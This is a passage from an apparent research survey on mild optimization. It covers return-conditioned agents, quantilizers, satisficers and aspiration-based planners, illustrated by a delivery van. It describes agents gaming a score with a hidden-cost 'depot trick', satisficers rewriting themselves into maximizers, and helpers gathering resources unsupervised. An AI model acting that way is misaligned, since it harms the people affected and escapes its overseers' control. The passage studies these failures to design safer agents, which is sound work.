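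Learning errors don't have to be concentrated in runs with rare returns. The network may generalize well to a rare return from runs with other returns, as Decision Transformer seemed to do on Atari. The programmer can also train the network on the rare runs more often, which raises their share of the loss. But 0.1% of 10,000 shifts is only ten shifts, and repeating them adds no information about what other drivers would have done.

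*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) restates a theoretical bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues on how far an agent's average return falls short of its target. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of recorded runs, so halving it takes sixteen times as many runs.

### Russo's bound on the effect of learning error

Russo proves a result about learning error for agents that imitate successful runs. Let Δ be the excess loss on those runs, added up over all the steps of a run. Then:

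|network's chance of success − exact policy's chance of success| ≤ √(MΔ/2)

M measures how much more often the exact policy reaches some situation than the successful recorded runs did. (The proposition as printed inverts this ratio, but the proof requires the version given here.) M is 1 in a deterministic world with a fixed start, and about 90 at the blocked road. With Δ = 0.001, the bound is 2.2 percentage points if M is 1 and 21 points if M is 90.

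The proposition is about success, not hidden cost, but its proof also covers harm because it limits how much the probability of any event can change, including an injury. Like the limit for nearly deterministic worlds, this one allows the rate of harm to rise by a fixed amount. If the exact policy injures someone in one shift in a million, an increase of 2.2 percentage points would mean an injury in about one shift in 45.

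For harm that the exact policy never causes, the same proof gives a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−MΔ). The slip-road agent reaches this limit exactly, since its excess loss over 1,000 steps is about 1 and 1 − e⁻¹ is 63%. To keep such harm to fewer than one shift in a million, MΔ, the excess loss over the whole shift, would have to be below about one in a million. An operator could hardly confirm this, because the measured loss includes the drivers' own unpredictability, and nobody knows exactly how much of the loss comes from that.

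### Targets within the data, in its gaps and beyond it

A network has to generalize more when fewer training examples have returns near the commanded one. If thousands of shifts earned about 100 points, the training data has many examples relevant to a command for 100. The slip-road problem remains, but the network should get the common actions roughly right.

A moderate command can also specify a return that is rare in the training data. In the fleet where most shifts earned 2 or 10 points and one in 1,000 earned 6, the exact policy for 6 copies those few shifts. A network might instead blend the behaviour for 2 with the behaviour for 10, or ignore the command and follow whichever is more common. Blending can be dangerous when actions are continuous. Many of these networks output a single action, such as a steering angle, and are trained to minimize its squared error, so the best prediction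 is the average of the actions in the data. If half the drivers steered left around a parked lorry and half steered right, the average angle would take the vehicle into the lorry.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a command far above any recorded return as a request to extrapolate, which the training objective does not constrain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about high targets and adds that an agent given a low target may imitate mediocre runs. The transformer architecture is probably not the cause of these problems, since the survey reports that a simpler network trained on the same kind of command matches Decision Transformer on most simulated walking tasks with far fewer parameters.

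A moderate target can move outside the range of the training data partway through a run, because the agent subtracts each reward from the return it still has to earn, called the return-to-go. If a van is told to scan 100 parcels and has already scanned 103, its return-to-go is −3. No recorded driver had a negative return-to-go, since scans only add points. After a bad morning, the van might instead need 60 scans in the last half hour, which no recorded driver managed.

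An agent can still miss the commanded return when the records contain every action in every situation. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for agents that see only the current situation and the return-to-go. For any method of training such agents, there is a deterministic task, with rewards of at most one point per step, where the records have this full coverage but the agent falls at least half a point short when commanded to earn the best possible return. The records give the sum of the later rewards but not each reward, so two tasks with different rewards can produce identical training data. The theorem is about the best return, but a similar difficulty arises when the command is a moderate total that no single run earned. For example, one driver's good morning and another's slow afternoon might add up to 100 even though no recorded shift did.

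### How closely trained agents follow a command

Chen and colleagues found a close match between target and achieved returns in 2021, but later tests have found a weaker one. Yang and Zhang tested agents on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, using D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs. They set targets ranging from the lowest to the highest reference score, ran each agent 30 times per target, and measured the root-mean-square gap between target and achieved scores. Scores are normalized so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

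Several of the methods Yang and Zhang compared add a value function, a second network that estimates how many points will follow from an action. QT and QCS use it to push the agent towards actions with high estimated values. In Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, it is meant to make higher commands lead to actions with higher estimated values.

| Method | Use of the value function | Average gap, nine datasets | Gap, HalfCheetah "medium" data | Average score on high commands |
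|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | none | 21.4 | 29.2 | 76.2 |
| QT | favours high-value actions | 34.2 | 28.1 | 89.8 |
| QCS | favours high-value actions | 32.8 | 28.9 | 90.3 |
| Q-Align DT | orders the commands | 9.0 | 12.4 | 95.2 |

If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that ignores them and always scores 50 has a gap of 100/√12, or 28.9. In the HalfCheetah column, the first three methods all come close to that figure, which fits Yang and Zhang's observation that most models hardly responded to commands on this robot. An agent that always scores 50 would seem to follow commands perfectly if the operator tested only a command of 50, so the operator has to try other commands as well to find out whether a moderate command has any effect.

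QT and QCS achieve higher returns than Decision Transformer but match the target return less closely on average. Yang and Zhang attribute the poorer match to the push towards high-value actions, which applies whatever the target is. An operator who asks one of these agents for a moderate return may therefore get one that tries for a high return.

Q-Align DT follows commands much better on most datasets, although RADT, a rival that changes the network's architecture, beat it on two of the nine. On HalfCheetah, higher commands made the robot run faster and lower ones made it move more cautiously. Low targets were still the weak point in some versions. When Yang and Zhang trained the value function without raising the commands, most of the extra error appeared there. They suspect the reason is that there are many ways to score badly and the value function barely distinguishes between them.

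Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, also set out to make agents hit their targets. Their agent, Doctor, draws a number of commands close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and carries out the action whose estimated value is nearest the request. In a small maze, it earned more at each of 300 steps the closer it was to a goal. They show three runs:

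| Commanded return | Achieved return |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37.80 |
| 40 | 46.85 |
| 80 | 80.16 |

Pei and colleagues present these runs as aligned with their targets. That is fair for the run with the highest target, but the middle run overshot its target by 17%, and the description is generous for the lowest, which earned almost four times its target. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate that accuracy at high targets need not extend to low ones.

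In a larger test, they compared Doctor with a version that skipped the value check, using several targets on each of three robots. With the check, the average gap between target and achieved return fell from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 on Hopper and from 28.6 to 12.0 on Walker2d. They also removed the best runs from two datasets. Doctor still stayed closer to its targets than Decision Transformer did, even for targets somewhat above the highest return left in the data.

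Their test on EpiCare, a simulation of medical treatment, comes closest to measuring whether a moderate command reduces harm. The records came from a simulated clinician who avoided high-risk treatments. Pei and colleagues gave a moderate command, 40% of the highest recorded return, and then an ambitious one, 80%, and measured both clinical benefit and adverse events. Decision Transformer barely responded to the change. Compared with plain imitation of the records, Doctor had 22% more benefit and 52% fewer adverse events under the moderate command, and 65% more benefit and 40% fewer adverse events under the ambitious one. The moderate command therefore produced about 26% less benefit than the ambitious one and about 20% fewer adverse events.

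That is evidence that a moderate command can be safer, though the trade-off is not especially good. Plain imitation had the most adverse events of the three, so most of the improvement in safety came from using the method at all, and the rest from lowering the command.

An operator who can measure harm might command a low level of it directly. Constrained Decision Transformer takes one target for reward and another for a measured safety cost, and lowers each as reward and cost accumulate during the run. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested trained versions with the reward target set to the best recorded return, and found that the actual safety cost did not reliably match the commanded one. Like the reward target, the commanded cost is an input to the network, and the agent can exceed it.

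### Whether the improved agents still imitate

The safety case for return conditioning depends on imitation, so it matters how these methods get their better results. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this using a task with only one situation. An action is a number a, and its reward is 1 − a², so the best action is zero. The training data contain only actions further than 0.5 from zero. Decision Transformer had little ability to choose actions outside the data, while methods that used a value function could do so.

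Lin and colleagues' own method starts from the action that Decision Transformer proposes, moves it in small steps towards higher estimated value, and carries out the best action found. They count this as a success, since the missing actions were better. But the agent is now a maximizer that searches near the data, and the search does not use the commanded return. For a delivery van, the missing actions might include scanning parcels in the depot yard.

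Doctor keeps more of the imitation, because every action it considers comes from a network trained on the records. If it draws N candidates, no action can become more than N times as likely as its average probability under the nearby commands, just as when an operator picks the best of N samples. This limit is weak for large N, and it applies at each step. Pei and colleagues got their best results with 300 candidates. With that many, an action to which the network wrongly gives a probability of 0.1% appears among the candidates 26% of the time, and the agent takes it if its estimated value is closest to the target.

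Doctor's method of choosing actions also brings back something a pure imitator avoids: treating the requested return as a goal and picking whatever action best achieves it. Pei and colleagues define an action's ideal value as the return that follows if the agent then continues as well as the data allow. Taken literally, this means an agent told to earn 40 points when 100 are possible should look for an action after which 40 is the best it can still do, such as leaving most of the parcels at the depot or damaging the van. The trained value function only approximates this ideal, but a low target could still favor actions that throw away opportunities.

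Q-Align DT lies somewhere between imitation and maximization, depending on the command. Training combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty when a higher command leads to an action of lower estimated value. Commands that are already in the right order incur no penalty, so at a moderate command the prediction loss still has much of the influence on the agent's actions. Yang and Zhang prove that, if the data cover all possible actions, the agent approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the command grows without limit. They regard this as a strength, because the agent doesn't behave erratically when someone asks for an absurdly high return. For mild optimization it is a reason to cap the command, since raising the command far enough can turn the agent into a maximizer.

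### Quantilizers with a learned base distribution

Learning error also affects quantilizers. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the distribution it samples from. If that distribution is a network trained to imitate trusted people, it includes the network's mistakes. Suppose people would never take an action that costs £1 million, but the network gives it a probability of 0.1%. The network's expected cost from that action is £1,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost can be £100,000, and with q = 0.001, the quantilizer may take the action every time. The theorem still holds, but it limits the quantilizer's cost relative to the network's, not the people's.

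Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this problem for agents with a KL penalty, which they describe as closely related to quantilization. They point out that KL divergence, unlike distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The trusted policy and the new agent can both be very close to the learned model while the new agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. Their proof uses a case like the slip road, where the trusted policy never takes an action that the other two take with a small probability.

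Their main theorem explains why even an ideal learner would make such mistakes. It concerns a Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. One hypothesis about the van drivers is that they will go on driving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until a certain bridge first closes, then do whatever earns the most points. If the bridge has never closed, both hypotheses fit the records equally well. The second takes longer to describe, but if it needs k extra bits, its weight is still at least 2⁻ᵏ times that of the first.

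So when the bridge does close, the imitator gives a small but definite probability to ruthless score-seeking, however decent the drivers were. With k = 10, which is unrealistically small, the probability is about 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q no larger than that probability could fill its whole top fraction with such behaviour. More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow.

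Real networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem doesn't establish how they behave. Cohen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, an open language model. They found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They also acknowledge that their argument requires strategies for near-maximal reward to be simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

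They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything it can't rule out. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version needs too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.

A moderate command limits how much conditioning can amplify a learning error. If one run in ten meets the command under the learned model, conditioning raises a mistaken probability of one in a million to at most one in 100,000. If almost all the runs that meet the command score ruthlessly, conditioning mostly selects those runs, even if their probability under the model is a mistake. The tenfold limit holds only for exact conditioning on whole runs. A network trained to act on commands directly adds its own errors.

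An operator can avoid part of the problem by choosing among real outputs of the base distribution. If ten experienced drivers each write a plan for today's round and a program picks the one with the highest expected score, no network has to estimate what drivers would do, so the tenfold limit applies to the drivers themselves. To build his quantilizers, Carey also ranked real human runs, but he then trained networks to imitate the best ones, which reintroduced learning error.

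The same approach works when the trusted base is a language model that the operator has tested thoroughly. Suppose the model produced 100,000 complete answers to similar requests, none of which caused serious harm. The true rate of serious harm is then probably below three in 100,000, so the best of 100 fresh answers would have less than a 0.3% chance of causing it. The model doesn't have to imitate people accurately, because the operator trusts it based on its observed behavior. Training a second model on the selected answers, as one of Jermyn's commenters suggested, would save computation, but the second model could take actions that the tested model never took.

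## Planners that aim at a target instead of a maximum

Return-conditioned policies and quantilizers are moderate because they draw on past or trusted behaviour. An agent with a model of its environment could instead plan its own way to a moderate return, but its moderation would then have to come from the goal it plans for. The oldest goal of this kind is satisficing, which means reaching an outcome that is good enough.

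The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. Real people usually can't do that calculation. In Simon's account, they search until they find an option that reaches their aspiration level, and take it. In 1956 he introduced the word "satisficing" for this, from "satisfy" and "suffice". For example, a man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above that as very satisfactory. Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000.

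Dumas (2023) points out in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* that a maximizer also counts as a satisficer under Simon's definition. This matters little for a theory of house sellers, because offers arrive one at a time and a seller who turns down $16,000 may never see $25,000. It matters more for a planner that can compare every offer at once, because the threshold gives it no reason to stop at $16,000.

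### Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a satisficing agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent would also meet its goal if it first sent a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressed the button. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, and that a designer who wants the agent to do the minimum has to specify what "minimum" means.

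The natural reply is to specify how the agent chooses. It could take the first acceptable plan it finds, but its safety would then depend on its search order. Or it could draw at random from the acceptable plans that trusted people would produce, which is close to quantilization.

Four years earlier, Armstrong (2011) had raised a more specific worry in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, arguing that an agent able to rewrite itself can satisfice very easily by becoming a maximizer. Because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, becoming a maximizer gives an expected score at least as high as remaining a satisficer. If the agent's own plan for reaching the threshold is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier route.

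This shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that it is necessary. As a commenter under the post suggested, an agent that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change. Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case where the agent does have to change. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can expect to reach her threshold only by becoming a maximizer.

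An agent that chose a whole strategy before the toss would not need to rewrite itself, because it could plan from the start to refuse the nine. Armstrong concluded from this that such an agent would behave like a maximizer anyway in many situations. It does so here only because nine is the highest expectation the game allows. With a threshold of 8.5, either strategy would meet the threshold, and the agent would choose between them using its tie-breaking rule.

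Other commenters changed the goal itself. An agent that only needs the expected number of paperclips to reach a threshold would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips, but counts only the first nine, would reject that gamble. But it is still a maximizer, and Armstrong expected agents with bounded goals to keep recounting their paperclips to become ever more certain of the number.

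Another suggestion was a two-sided goal, worth 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal has a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just another maximizer with a bounded utility function. He was right, but the two-sided goal removes the incentive to become a paperclip maximizer, which his argument relied on.

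A two-sided goal, such as keeping the number of paperclips between 8 and 11, does not remove the incentive to build something dangerous. One commenter thought the real problem was that a satisficer might build a helper to gather resources, and that the helper could continue unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its goal. A helper that gathers resources to keep the number of paperclips in that range would also be compatible with the two-sided goal.

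The SatisfIA project builds agents around goals with both a lower and an upper limit, called aspirations. It rejects satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective of which more is better, even if it stops early. An aspiration can concern a quantity for which more is not better, such as global mean temperature, which the project suggests keeping between zero and two degrees of warming.

### An aspiration carried from step to step

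*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) and the SatisfIA work by Heitzig and his co-authors describe a planner for a single measured quantity. The planner needs a model of the task that gives the possible states, the probability of each result of each action, and the expected change in the quantity at each step. The operator states an aspiration, such as 2.5 apples, and the agent has to make the expected total of these changes over the run equal to it.

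Before acting, the planner works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible. Write V⁻(s) and V⁺(s) for these two limits in state s, and Q⁻(s, a) and Q⁺(s, a) for the limits after the agent takes action a there. If δ is the change at this step and s′ is the next state, then:

Q⁻(s, a) = E[δ + V⁻(s′)] and Q⁺(s, a) = E[δ + V⁺(s′)]

V⁻(s) is the smallest Q⁻(s, a) among the available actions, and V⁺(s) is the largest Q⁺(s, a). Both are zero when the task is over.

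Any aspiration between V⁻ and V⁺ of the starting state is feasible. One crude way to meet it is to toss a weighted coin and then either maximize or minimize for the whole run. Heitzig and his co-authors reject this because an agent told to restore the climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the right temperature on average. Their own algorithm looks for less extreme actions:

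1. For each action, the agent keeps its current aspiration if that lies within the action's range. Otherwise it uses the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and one whose aspiration is no lower.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average to the current one.
4. It acts and sees what happens. Its new aspiration has the same relative position in the new state's range as the old one had in the action's range.

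In their example, a household robot goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport, which gets there before closing time only two times in three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. With an aspiration of 2.5 apples, the first step gives:

| Action | Range of expected apples | Aspiration for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
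| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the candidates are walking and staying at home, the robot walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples when it does, for an average of 2.5. If it considers public transport instead, it can choose it without randomizing, because the action's aspiration is already 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market in time, its new aspiration is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. If it arrives too late, its aspiration is zero. It arrives in time with probability 2/3, so the average is again 2.5.

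The same rule works when the agent still has actions to take after either outcome. Suppose an action changes nothing immediately and leads with equal probability to a state with the range [0, 4] or one with the range [2, 10]. Averaging the ends gives the action a range of [1, 7]. An aspiration of 4 is halfway along that range, so the new aspiration is halfway along the range of whichever state the agent reaches. That is 2 in the first state and 6 in the second, which average to 4.

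The general proof takes two lines. Let λ be the relative position of the action's aspiration in its range, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. The expected change plus the expected new aspiration is then:

E[δ + (1 − λ)V⁻(s′) + λV⁺(s′)] = (1 − λ)E[δ + V⁻(s′)] + λE[δ + V⁺(s′)]
= (1 − λ)Q⁻(s, a) + λQ⁺(s, a)

The last line is the aspiration the agent had for the action, so the average stays the same when the outcome becomes known. It also stays the same when the agent mixes its candidates, because the agent chooses the probabilities to keep it the same. When the task ends, the remaining aspiration is zero, so the expected total equals the aspiration the operator stated.

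A Decision Transformer adjusts its target more simply, by subtracting each reward as it arrives. In the example with the two ranges, an agent that used subtraction with an aspiration of 5 would still aim for 5 in both states, because it would have received no reward yet. It can get at most 4 in one of them, so it would average 4.5. Rescaling gives aspirations of about 2.7 and 7.3, which average 5, but it can make totals vary more between runs.

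### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees the expected total, provided that the model is correct and the aspiration is feasible. It puts no limit on hidden cost. In the delivery company from the earlier worked case, a careful round averages 90 scans and an ordinary one 105, while the depot trick earns 200. A planner with an aspiration of 100 could use either of these mixtures:

| Mixture | Expected scans | Expected hidden cost |
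|---|---|---|
| Careful round 1/3, ordinary round 2/3 | 100 | £3.33 |
| Careful round 10/11, depot trick 1/11 | 100 | £181.82 |

The recorded drivers had an expected hidden cost of £26.50, so one mixture is much safer than their behaviour and the other much worse. If the depot trick cost £2 billion instead of £2,000, the second mixture would meet the aspiration just as well. The algorithm allows any way of picking the two candidates, so separate safety criteria could be used, but the proof doesn't depend on those criteria.

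Some extreme behaviour can come from the algorithm itself. If the agent takes an action whose range excludes its aspiration, it starts from one end of that range and must maximize or minimize from then on. Heitzig and his co-authors suggest calculating the ranges from two more moderate policies, which would avoid some of these extremes. With the current ranges, the planner also has to calculate what a maximizer would achieve, even if it never acts on the result. If an operator asks for the highest feasible total, the planner will maximize.

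Errors in the agent's model cause errors in the total it achieves. If the action with two possible outcomes actually leads to the better range 70% of the time, an agent with an aspiration of 4 will average 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. That miss may be small for a household that wants apples, but it could matter a great deal if the target is a global temperature.

The theorem also does not settle the worry about dangerous helpers. Heitzig and his colleagues consider a rule against causing other agents to maximize, but leave it outside the project's scope for now.

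### Several measures at once

An operator could reduce hidden cost by measuring more. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2025) extends the planner to any number d of measures. An aspiration is then a set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. For example, an operator who wants ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each would accept every combination of apples, oranges and cost where the fruit adds up to ten and the cost is at most €10. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

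With one measure, the feasible totals form an interval, but with several they form a shape that can have so many corners that it takes a long time to compute. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simpler shape that fits inside it. They choose d + 1 reference policies, where d is the number of measures, and calculate the expected totals of each. These totals are the corners of the simpler shape, which is a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. Every point inside it is feasible because the agent can reach it by mixing the reference policies.

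A point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and these weights replace the relative position used with one measure. When the agent reaches a new state, it applies the same weights to the corners of the new triangle. As with one measure, the expectation stays the same because averaging over outcomes and averaging over corners can happen in either order. If the aspiration is a set instead of a point, the agent moves the whole set and shrinks it where necessary to fit into the new triangle.

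To choose its next action, the agent freely picks one candidate from the available actions. It also picks one candidate for each corner, to pull the average back if the freely chosen candidate would move it too far in some direction. It then gives the freely chosen candidate the highest probability consistent with the aspiration. With one measure, the agent mixes an action of its choice with another that counteracts it.

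The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set, as long as the set overlaps the starting triangle. The task must have a finite number of states, the agent must know the probabilities, and no run may return to a state it has left. A designer can meet the last condition by adding the time to the state, which increases the number of states.

Calculating the totals of the reference policies takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and a next state). The time needed to choose each action afterwards is proportional to the number of actions and grows with a power of d. Dima and colleagues do not prove a limit on the time needed to find suitable reference policies, but they conjecture that the number of attempts grows in proportion to d. In 1,000 random tasks for each d from one to eight, the average number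 of attempts stayed below 2d + 1.

These computing requirements are moderate only relative to the number of states, which can be enormous. Each of the random tasks had just ten steps, with two actions per step and two possible results per action, yet had more than a million final states.

The extension is most useful for safety when a measure records whether an event happens, because the measure's expected total is then the probability of that event. The operator can ask for a probability of at least 90% for a desirable event and at most 1% for a harmful one. In the earlier example, the van finds its road blocked on 10% of days. A planner required only to deliver on 95% of days has to use the pavement on at least 5% of days, at a hidden cost of £1,000 each time. But it may also use the pavement when the road is clear, and so could use it on as many as 95% of days. Its expected hidden cost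 can therefore be anything from £50 to £950.

If pavement driving is a second measure, limited to 1% of days, the planner can deliver on 90% of days but no more than 91%, because every delivery beyond 90% requires driving on the pavement. A request for 95% is therefore infeasible. The return-conditioned agent had no such limit and drove on the pavement on 10.9% of days. But with this limit, pavement driving is no longer a hidden harm, because the operator had to think of it in advance and the model had to predict it correctly.

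One commenter under Armstrong's post hoped that this might be less of a restriction for an agent with hundreds of targets, because the more things people value that it has to secure, the harder it becomes to ruin others, which are likely to be connected to them. That seems plausible for everyday harms like late parcels or damaged goods, but no theorem supports it, and a rare disaster may leave every measured total within its range.

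### Learning the ranges instead of computing them

For most tasks, nobody has a finite model with known probabilities. An earlier paper, *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023), tried to get agents to learn to meet an aspiration by trial and error. It started from Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that will follow each action. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest Q-value in the next situation.

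The simplest variant aims at every step for a fixed point between the lowest and highest Q-values, set by a parameter λ. Setting λ = 0 minimizes, λ = 1 maximizes, and λ = 0.5 aims halfway. The relationship between λ and the expected return depends on the task, so an operator could not tell from λ alone how close the agent was to maximizing. In a game where actions affect only the immediate reward, the expected return rises linearly with λ. In a small task where actions also affect the next situation, Dumas found an expected return of 20λ², so an agent set to 0.5 earns 5, a quarter of the maximum.

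They then had the agent rescale its aspiration at each step, as the planner does. This requires three estimates for every action: the return if the agent continues towards its aspiration, and the returns if it takes the lowest-valued or highest-valued action next. They tested the method with neural networks on a repeated slot-machine game, a boat race on a small grid and an empty room with an exit. They also blended rescaling with plain subtraction. Agents that relied mostly on subtraction came closest to their targets, even though subtraction lacks the theoretical guarantee.

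Dumas and Heitzig attribute the failure to rescaling's need for accurate Q-values, which the agent uses to calculate its relative position. A maximizer only needs to know which action is best, so its estimates can all be far too low as long as their order is correct. The three estimates used in rescaling and the agent's behaviour also depend on one another, so an error in one can spread to the rest. With subtraction, an agent that has earned too much early in a run can often make up for it by avoiding rewards later.

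An agent that underestimates how much reward it can get may overshoot its target, which matters for safety. In the slot-machine game, the agents began training with small Q-values, so every target looked hard to reach. They started each run with the actions that seemed to earn the most, whatever the target, and overshot. Later in training, they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of a run, which brought the average down to the target. A delivery agent with the same fault might believe it can get at most 90 scans, and so respond to a request for 100 by maximizing.

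A later version trained two separate agents, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, and used their estimates as the ends of the range. This makes training more stable, and the operator can change the aspiration without retraining. After 100,000 steps on the slot-machine game and the boat race, both agents had settled on their final behaviour, but their estimates were still too low and rescaling did worse than subtraction. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up. The method still did poorly in the empty room, probably because one agent mostly lingered in a corner while the other headed for the exit, so they learned about different places. Dumas and Heitzig had not tested this explanation.

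Dumas concluded that the method was not yet stable enough to replace ordinary maximizing agents. Heitzig's project moved to planning with a known model, where its members could study how an agent decides without also having to train it. Dima and colleagues have since returned briefly to learning. They mention preliminary experiments with a single measure that suggest an agent can learn the reference policies, but they give no figures.

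*Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) gives a stronger learning result for satisficing with a threshold. Its learner accepts any policy whose average reward exceeds a given level. If such a policy exists, the learner can achieve constant regret relative to that level, meaning that its expected cumulative shortfall stays below a fixed amount however long it runs. But the learner may settle on any policy above the level, including the depot trick.

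## Meeting the target in every run or only on average

The aspiration planner guarantees an expected total, which is the average over all possible runs. An operator who asks for 100 parcels may instead want 100 parcels today, or a good chance of at least 100. These goals call for different reactions to luck. The van at the blocked road took its drastic action just after bad luck, so the choice of goal affects harm as well as accuracy.

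### Three meanings of a target

Write R for the return of a run and T for the target. The operator might want:

- an average return equal to the target, E[R] = T
- a return close to the target in each run, which makes the average squared miss E[(R − T)²] small
- a high chance of reaching the target, P(R ≥ T)

The average squared miss has two parts:

E[(R − T)²] = (E[R] − T)² + Var(R)

The first part is the squared bias, which depends on how far the average return lies from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how widely single runs scatter around their average. With a target of 5, three simple agents compare like this:

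| Agent earns | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared miss | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, evenly | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Always 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Always 9 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The agent that earns 0 or 10 meets the target of 5 exactly on average, but never in a single run. The agent that always earns 4 comes closest to the target in each run but never reaches the threshold.

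A test can easily miss this kind of variation between runs. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* scores each version of its agent by the gap between the target and the average return, over ten targets. That is the right test for an agent meant to meet the target only on average, but an agent whose returns alternated between 0 and 10 would get a perfect score for a target of 5.

Dima and colleagues describe the goal of a Decision Transformer as an expected return equal to the target. But it is trained to imitate individual runs that earned the target. If every recorded run earned 0 or 10, a planner could meet an aspiration of 5 on average by earning 0 half the time and 10 the other half, while a return-conditioned policy would have no run to imitate. If some runs earned 5 and the outcomes didn't depend on chance, an ideal return-conditioned policy would earn 5 every time. In a game of chance, it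 isn't guaranteed to earn the target in each run or even on average, as in the slot machine example.

### How luck changes the next action

A return-conditioned agent reacts to luck through its return-to-go. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the older values of this number only record what the agent has already earned. If past rewards reveal nothing else about the state of the world, only the latest value matters for the next action. Their version of Decision Transformer uses only the latest value, and it scored higher than the original on simulated walking tasks.

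Suppose a van has a target of 100 scans and reaches noon in a familiar part of town. After an ordinary morning it has 50 scans still to earn, after a lucky one 10, and after a bad one 80. The records contain three kinds of afternoon from this point:

| Afternoon | Share of records | Chance of exactly 10 more | Chance of exactly 50 more | Chance of exactly 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 90% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.1% |
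| Long break | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Speeding | 5% | 4% | 2% | 6% |

Bayes' rule then gives the mix that the agent imitates:

| Afternoon | 10 still to earn | 50 still to earn | 80 still to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 11% | 98% | 23% |
| Long break | 63% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Speeding | 25% | 1.4% | 77% |

After a bad morning, the agent imitates drivers who recovered, most of whom sped. After a lucky morning, it mostly idles, which only delays parcels, but it also speeds five times as often as the recorded drivers did. Some speeding drivers earned only ten more scans because they crashed, so when the agent needs only a few more scans, it sometimes imitates the driving that led to those crashes.

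The agent copies the speeding but cannot make itself crash at the right moment. If it doesn't crash, it keeps scanning and its return-to-go soon reaches zero. It then imitates drivers who earned nothing more that day, whether they had parked or crashed.

A threshold command avoids this problem. Once the van has scanned 100 parcels, every way of driving satisfies "at least 100", so the command has no further effect and the agent drives like the average recorded driver. Another remedy is to end the run when the van reaches its target. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) mentions a stopping rule of this kind for agents that keep a running total of their rewards. This rule doesn't help just before the target, when the van has ten scans to go.

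The aspiration planner reacts to luck in the opposite way, raising its aspiration after good luck and lowering it after bad. The robot aimed for 3.75 apples when it reached the market by public transport, and for none when it arrived too late. It does not try to make up for the missed market, and the better runs bring the average back up to the target.

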